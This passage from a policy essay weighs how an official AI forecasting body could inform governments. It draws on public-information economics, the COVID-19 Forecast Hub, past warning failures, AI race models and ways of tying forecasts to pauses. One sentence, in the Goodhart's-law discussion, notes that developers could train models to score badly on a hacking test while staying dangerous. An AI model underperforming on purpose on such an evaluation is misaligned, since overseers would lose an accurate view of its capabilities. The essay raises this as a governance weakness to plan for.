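Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply, *Social value of public information*, but noted that the second limit rises as *r* approaches 1. At *r* = 0.95, the public forecast needs 90% of the precision of a private estimate to be worth publishing. They also dropped the assumption that the public forecast and the private estimates err independently, since both may contain the same error if a mistaken view is widely held. In their example, a central bank can use two sources, one of which shares the market's mistake. When the shared mistake in that source is fairly large, the expected loss is 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources and 0.35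 if it publishes only the independent one, which is less precise. Svensson considered a smaller shared mistake more realistic, and in that case using both sources is better.

Shared errors are another reason for an AI body to run tests of its own, since banks can already read the published benchmark scores.

Svensson's condition looks easy to meet for most users of AI forecasts, because few hospitals or banks could estimate next year's AI capabilities as well as a specialised body with access to unreleased models. It is harder to meet for the developers, who may know much more than the body does. *The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed* (Chan, 2021) found that when only some people have private information, the gain from a better public forecast always exceeds the loss from neglected private information. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value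 of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) was less favourable to publishing when the authority also intervenes directly, as a central bank does by setting interest rates. A body that only publishes forecasts has no other way to use its information.

But the expected loss doesn't show whether the banks all make the same mistake, which matters in a disaster. With no public forecast, the banks' errors are independent, so some spend too much and others too little. At α = 1 the average loss falls to 0.68, but 0.64 of that comes from the public forecast's error, which all the banks share. If one bank in ten is badly protected, the other nine can keep payments moving while it recovers, but they can't do so if a reassuring forecast has left all ten badly protected. Morris and Shin note that public forecasts look worse if society cares about the average decision as well as about each individual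 one.

Private estimates also cost money, so banks that rely mostly on the official forecast may stop paying for them. If every bank in the table dismissed its analysts after the forecast reached a precision of 1, the expected loss would return to 1.00, the same as before anyone published a forecast, and the banks would save only the analysts' salaries. A regulator could guard against this by requiring large banks to keep testing their own systems whatever the official alert level.

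The model gives only limited support to competing public bodies. If everyone reads two forecasts with independent errors, their precisions add, so two forecasts with a precision of 1/2 each are as good as one with a precision of 1. Nobody has measured *r* for decisions about AI, so the numbers here illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size.

### One publisher and many forecasters

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined a single publisher with competing forecasters. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started it in 2020 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, research teams submitted forecasts for the next few weeks, including deaths in each state. The teams used the same definitions and format, and gave a full range of possible outcomes as well as a central estimate. The hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC published,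 and kept every team's forecast on a public website.

In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the forecasts of deaths from the hub, to which more than 90 groups had contributed. From April 2020 to October 2021, the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts at both state and national level. Only about two thirds of the 27 individual models that took part throughout beat a simple baseline that projected the latest figures forward. An official who had picked one team at the start could easily have picked one that did worse than the baseline.

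The ensemble did less well at forecasting cases, which change direction sooner than deaths do. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined state forecasts from August 2020 to December 2021 and again found that ensembles did better than other approaches. But while cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the results, so the forecasts were least reliable when hospitals most needed them. An ensemble forecasting AI progress would probably have the same weakness if that progress suddenly sped up.

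Combining many models also can't correct an error that they all make. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe how nearly all the models used to project ozone loss from 1974 onwards left out certain chemical reactions that most researchers had dismissed years before. In 1985 other scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned out to explain it. An average of the models would have missed the hole, so the few scientists who had worried about those reactions would have been more useful to a government than another dozen models.

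An AI hub would need to preserve dissent. From the summer of 2020, the COVID-19 hub usually took the median of the teams' forecasts, which limited the effect of extreme forecasts. Suppose nine teams put the chance of an AI-driven blackout at 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 6%, 15% and 15%. The median is 4%. If the last two teams discover something alarming and raise their forecasts to 40%, the median is still 4%. The mean would rise from 6% to about 12%, but it wouldn't show that only two teams had changed their forecasts.

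The hub could require a team to publish a short explanation beside the headline number if its probability is more than three times the ensemble's or less than a third of it. If the reasons are secret, the team could publish its probability and give the explanation to a security-cleared committee. The publisher should not be able to remove a dissent or make a team revise its forecast before publication. Scoring each team separately would show over time whether teams that dissented on ordinary questions were usually right.

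The COVID-19 hub also had advantages that an AI hub would lack. New death counts arrived every week, most teams could work from the same public data, and dozens of groups already knew how to model epidemics. An AI hub would probably have to pay some teams to take part, and it should choose teams that don't all rely on the same language model.

Access is the hardest part to copy, because giving 90 groups the developers' secrets would lose the security advantage of a single body. The hub could instead admit three or four vetted teams to a secure site that it runs, while other teams forecast the same questions from public evidence. The hub should publish the two sets of forecasts separately, unless the gap between them would reveal a secret. If the teams with access weren't forecasting better than the others after a year or two, developers could reasonably ask why they were still sharing so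 much.

Urgent warnings should still come from one source. When hospitals may have to disconnect their networks within hours, the hub's publisher should issue a single instruction through the national cyber agency, along with the ensemble's probability. Dissenting teams could publish their numbers the same day, but not as separate alerts. To keep the majority from dismissing a real danger, the rules could let any two teams above the warning threshold force a review within 24 hours.

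American and Chinese teams could both submit forecasts to such a hub without their governments having to agree on a text or a number. Each country could keep its own warning service, as it does for weather. If the American teams put a risk at 5% and the Chinese teams put it at 25%, negotiators would at least know that both groups had answered the same question.

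## Whether shared forecasts lead to better decisions

A ministry can have an accurate forecast and still decide no better than before. For the forecast to help, the right official has to receive it, believe it, face a choice that depends on it and act on it, and the action has to work. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, a good forecast leads to a good result only about a third of the time. Better accuracy may help with belief but does little for the other four steps.

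Past warnings have failed at every step.

| Step | A warning that failed there |
|---|---|
| Received | In January 1986 engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard of the advice. |
| Believed | In 2008 the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the figure and asked for more study. A wave of roughly that height wrecked the plant in 2011. |
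| Relevant to a choice | In August 2001 the CIA told President Bush that Osama bin Laden wanted to attack inside the United States, but it gave no date and put no decision before him. |
| Acted on | In January 1994 the UN's commander in Rwanda reported that militias were preparing to kill Tutsis, and planned to seize their weapons. His superiors forbade the raid, and the genocide began in April. |
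| Effective | In early 2022 the United States publicly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and threatened sanctions. Russia invaded anyway. |

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, discusses several of these disasters in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). She argues that the signs of danger are often visible, but nobody puts them together convincingly enough to make people act.

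Stories like these make warnings look better than they were, because people look for warnings only after a disaster. Suppose 100 warnings each have a 10% chance of coming true, and ten do. An inquiry into the ten disasters will find that somebody had warned of every one. An official deciding beforehand would have seen all 100 warnings, including the 90 that would not come true.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) examined the problem more systematically in *Warning about war*, comparing how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They treated each warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of the warning or the listener. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), their findings challenge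 the habit of blaming officials for being unreceptive or lacking political will.

*Warning about War* identifies six main factors that affect whether a warning persuades anyone:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much a government has at stake politically in the country concerned
- the skill and credibility of the insiders who warn their superiors
- whether a few highly credible outsiders get involved
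- how many other problems compete for attention
- which policies officials already favour.

A forecasting body for AI could help with the diagnosis, and a good track record would make the body more credible. It could do much less about a crowded agenda or a government already committed to winning the AI race. The study covers only four conflicts, all in foreign policy, so it can't show how much each factor would matter for AI.

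Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts also go unused because they don't show officials how their choices would change the outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a cyberattack that would cost $1 billion, and a safeguard costs $50 million. Officials can't decide whether to buy the safeguard from the 20% forecast alone, because they also need to know how much it would lower the chance of an attack. If it lowers the chance to 19%, it saves $10 million on average, which is less than it costs. If it lowers the chance to 8%, it saves $120 million on average and is worth buying.

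Some decisions don't depend on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts and learn to evaluate AI systems regardless of whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The date matters more for measures that make sense on only one timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules. A forecasting body should therefore ask each ministry which of its decisions would change if the forecast were different. Ministries may not work this out on their own, since Sarma and colleagues say that planning based on forecasts rarely develops without direction from senior officials.

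### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A forecast could succeed at the first four steps and still make a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 point if its AI succeeds, 0 points if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* points if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity *e* is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences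 in safety do.

Two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 both choose full safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would win anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

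If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its level of precaution, *s*, at half that capability. A weak team takes more risks because its lack of precautions matters only if it wins, which it seldom does.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team can be sure of staying ahead only if its level of safety is no higher than its lead. If it took more precautions, the weaker team could overtake it by taking fewer and still have some chance of success. The weaker team would do so, because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster for two particular races and on average over all possible races.

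| What the teams know | Capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Publishing both teams' capabilities removes the risk when one team is far ahead, because the other can't catch up, but nearly triples it when the teams are close. On average, publishing increases the risk, because the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in uneven ones.

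The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, but real developers test their own models, so a forecasting body's choice would mostly be between the last two rows. Armstrong and colleagues find that publishing can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and skill matters little. If *e* and µ are both one half, their formulas give a 78% risk when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two in the original example, the risk is about 67% whether capabilities are private or public.

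In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in score nearly guarantees victory. A team that leads by 0.3 might win only 57% of the time in an indecisive race but would win more than 99% of the time in a highly decisive one.

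Openness looks better when luck plays a larger part in who wins the race. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a team with a lead of 0.3 would win more than about 86% of the time. As races become less decisive, cutting corners gains a team less. Close rivals who can see each other's capabilities then become more careful quite quickly, while teams without that knowledge adjust more slowly.

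Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent far more to build one quickly, and went ahead with the first test although some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

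Their missile example is less convincing. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But by their own figures, the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, going from 40 of its own that year to more than 1,000 by 1965.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Developers often overtake one another, which suggests that a small lead guarantees little. That could change if the first company to automate its research can use the automation to stay ahead.

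Both models also leave out most of what a forecasting body would publish. They assume that teams know exactly how much danger they add by cutting safety and are uncertain only about who is ahead. Real developers may underestimate the danger. In the two-team example, a team that thought cutting corners was half as dangerous as it is would no longer choose full safety, even if it knew neither team's capability. A trusted forecast could correct that mistake without revealing anything about the team's rival.

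The body should therefore be open about how dangerous the technology is, and more careful about revealing which laboratory leads and by how much. Revealing a lead is most likely to help when the lead is large, when rivals have overestimated each other, when luck matters a lot, or when rivals don't much mind who wins. But the body couldn't publish only large leads, because developers would learn that silence meant a close race. It would need a fixed rule, such as always publishing figures for the whole industry and never ranking unreleased models.

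### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AI progress can also speed it up or slow it down. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years.

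Chip companies came to treat Moore's law as a target, since any company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In 1994 the American chip industry's trade association used it as the baseline for a technology plan, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their research years ahead.

An official forecast that AI's time horizons will double every four months could have the same effect. A company content with a slower pace might raise more money to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because competitors will think cutting corners is more likely to win it. Their example, in 2023, was the excitement about language models, and they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many experts have since moved their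 estimates much earlier, so it can be hard to tell hype from a fair forecast when it is made.

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that couldn't handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Some countries that did much less repair work also had few failures, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody can say how much.

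A forecasting body needs a way to score such warnings. Suppose each hospital has a 30% chance of a serious AI-driven attack this year if it does nothing and a 6% chance if it updates its software, and the percentage of hospitals that update is twice the published probability. If the body publishes 30%, then 60% of hospitals update and only about 16% of hospitals suffer an attack. The warning has worked, but the forecast looks almost twice as high as it should have been. If the body publishes 20%, then 40% of hospitals update and about 20% suffer an attack, so the forecast is right.

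The body should publish all three numbers. A hospital needs the 30% and the 6% to decide whether to update, and an auditor can score the 20% against the attack rate across all hospitals. The auditor can also check the other two by counting attacks separately among hospitals that updated and those that didn't. This comparison is imperfect because hospitals that update quickly are probably better protected in other ways too.

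A single national decision has no comparison group. Suppose a forecasting body estimates the risk of an attack if a model is released and if it is blocked. If the government blocks the model and no attack follows, an auditor can score only the second forecast, so the body could have exaggerated the danger of release without harming its record. The body should therefore give the auditor the evidence behind both forecasts before the government decides. It also shouldn't count a year without an attack as a success for its warning, because the warning would then be judged correct whether or not an attack occurred.

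### Connecting a forecast to action

A law could leave the government free to ignore the body's forecasts, or it could require some response. The table compares four approaches, using the example of a forecast that there is more than a 10% chance of an AI-driven attack.

| Link to action | What happens above 10% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The body informs ministers | Ministers can ignore it |
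| Duty to reply | The government must answer in public by a deadline | The answer can be empty |
| Reassessment trigger | Officials must review plans that the law names | The review may be slow or change nothing |
| Automatic limit | The law restricts AI development or release at once | Companies and governments gain more by manipulating the forecast |

Some governments must already reply to independent experts. Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to respond to an independent committee's yearly progress report by 15 October. In the United States, the transportation secretary has 90 days to respond to recommendations from the board that investigates transport accidents. Neither body can force the government to follow its recommendations.

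An AI law could require ministers to reply within 30 days whenever the alert level rises to "warning". They would have to say whether they accept the probability, publish their own if they don't, and name the official responsible for the response. Under such a law, the officials who ignored the warnings before Mythos could still have done nothing, but they would have had to state that decision in a signed reply. According to King's College London, Meyer hopes that research on warnings will make it easier to hold decision-makers accountable when they reject a warning from a trustworthy source.

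Easterly also wants one person to be responsible. She proposes a council of senior security officials and technical leaders from AI companies that would meet weekly to consider incidents and new capabilities. It would send a classified assessment to a single White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She says this would need no new agency or law. This process would be faster than a public reply, but outsiders couldn't check what the official had ignored.

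Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that prompt a reassessment and are wary of tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. One reason is that people can't easily specify the right threshold in advance, and they disagree about what crossing it means. The right response may also depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

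Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, favours rules for public institutions, set in advance, that would automatically tighten access, require independent review or suspend a system if certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appeared. He hasn't tested the idea, but it is more plausible for a government's own AI tools than for a developer's research. A tax office can switch off a chatbot for a week and answer questions by telephone, whereas stopping a frontier laboratory costs far more and is harder to reverse.

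The cost of a pause makes the forecast worth manipulating. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion, and an honest forecast would put the chance of an attack at 11%. If the law imposes a pause above 10%, getting the forecast down to 9% saves the developer $2 billion. If the forecast is only advice, and each percentage point makes ministers three percentage points more likely to order a pause, the same two-point drop saves the developer an average of $120 million. A competitor would have a similar reason to push an honest forecast of 9% above the threshold.

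Euro-area governments, for example, almost never forecast a breach of their own deficit limit. Companies could also try to influence the evidence rather than the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a high score on a hacking test could trigger a pause, developers would have a reason to train models to do badly on that test without making them any less dangerous.

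An automatic limit can even make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose the law stops a release whenever the forecast chance of an attack is above 10%, and the chance is 30% if the developer releases the model and 6% if the law stops it. Any forecast above 10% would stop the release and lower the chance to 6%, while any forecast below 10% would let the release go ahead and leave the chance at 30%. Either forecast would be wrong. To avoid this, the law would have to use a forecast of what will happen if the release goes ahead, as Abaluck's plan does by using the risk if a laboratory continues as planned.

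Automatic limits do have one advantage, which is speed. IFP considers a future in which automated research produces jumps as large as Mythos every week or even every day. With weekly jumps, a government that took 30 days to respond would be about four jumps behind.

A law could impose a three-day hold that ends unless a named official extends it. This would provide some of that speed and give the developer less incentive to manipulate the forecast. If a six-month pause costs $2 billion, a three-day hold costs about $33 million at the same daily rate. The developer would still have that incentive if it expected the official to extend the hold, but a lower forecast would no longer guarantee that it avoided a long pause.

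### What "pacing" AI would require

The 1,300 employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 wanted the option of deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP calls "pacing" vague and would define it through the thresholds it proposes for the riskiest automated research. Companies that passed those thresholds would have incentives to shift to safer work. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

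IFP finds some evidence that companies are getting closer to fully automating their research. It is less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. A forecasting body would therefore have to make separate forecasts of the share of research that AI does and the speed of progress. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate. In that case, a company could cross a threshold for automation without becoming more dangerous than the current trend implied.

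IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to decide. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a government wants rules in place before AI can complete a month's work, or about 167 hours. The government has about 14 months if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and about two years if it doubles every seven. At the faster rate, a legislature that needs two years for a new law would be too late.

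The body would also have to forecast what would happen without a pause and what rivals would do during one. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 3% if a laboratory continues, 2% if it pauses for six months and keeps its lead, and 4% if a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival has less than a 50% chance of taking the lead. An American body could collect good evidence about American laboratories and still not know whether a Chinese rival's chance is below 50%. One of IFP's criteria is that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

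An agreement between rivals would also need monitoring, and the race models give a reason to limit what that monitoring reveals. Inspectors could report only whether each laboratory was below the threshold, not how far below. If the agreement collapsed, the rivals would then know less about how close the race was.

The most serious objection is that no institution is trusted widely enough to do this job. The United States rejects the UN panel's authority, China has little reason to believe an American agency, and many Americans would distrust a body that included Chinese officials. The companies have a conflict of interest because they would gain or lose billions from the result. A government that could pause a laboratory because of a forecast might also be tempted to use that power to punish a critic or protect a favoured company. IFP wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is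 likely to be misused.

Pacing AI development might not need one authority that everyone trusts. Most of the world's computing power for AI is in the United States, so Congress could begin with American laboratories and a body that both parties accept. Each country could use its own forecasters and share only simple measurements, such as how much electricity its data centres use. This would reduce the problem of trust, but an American pause would still depend on a forecast about China that Americans believed.

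A forecasting body also needs time to earn trust. If AI takes over all AI research by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated, a body founded in 2027 would have at most a year or two of scored forecasts by the time governments had to decide whether to rely on it.
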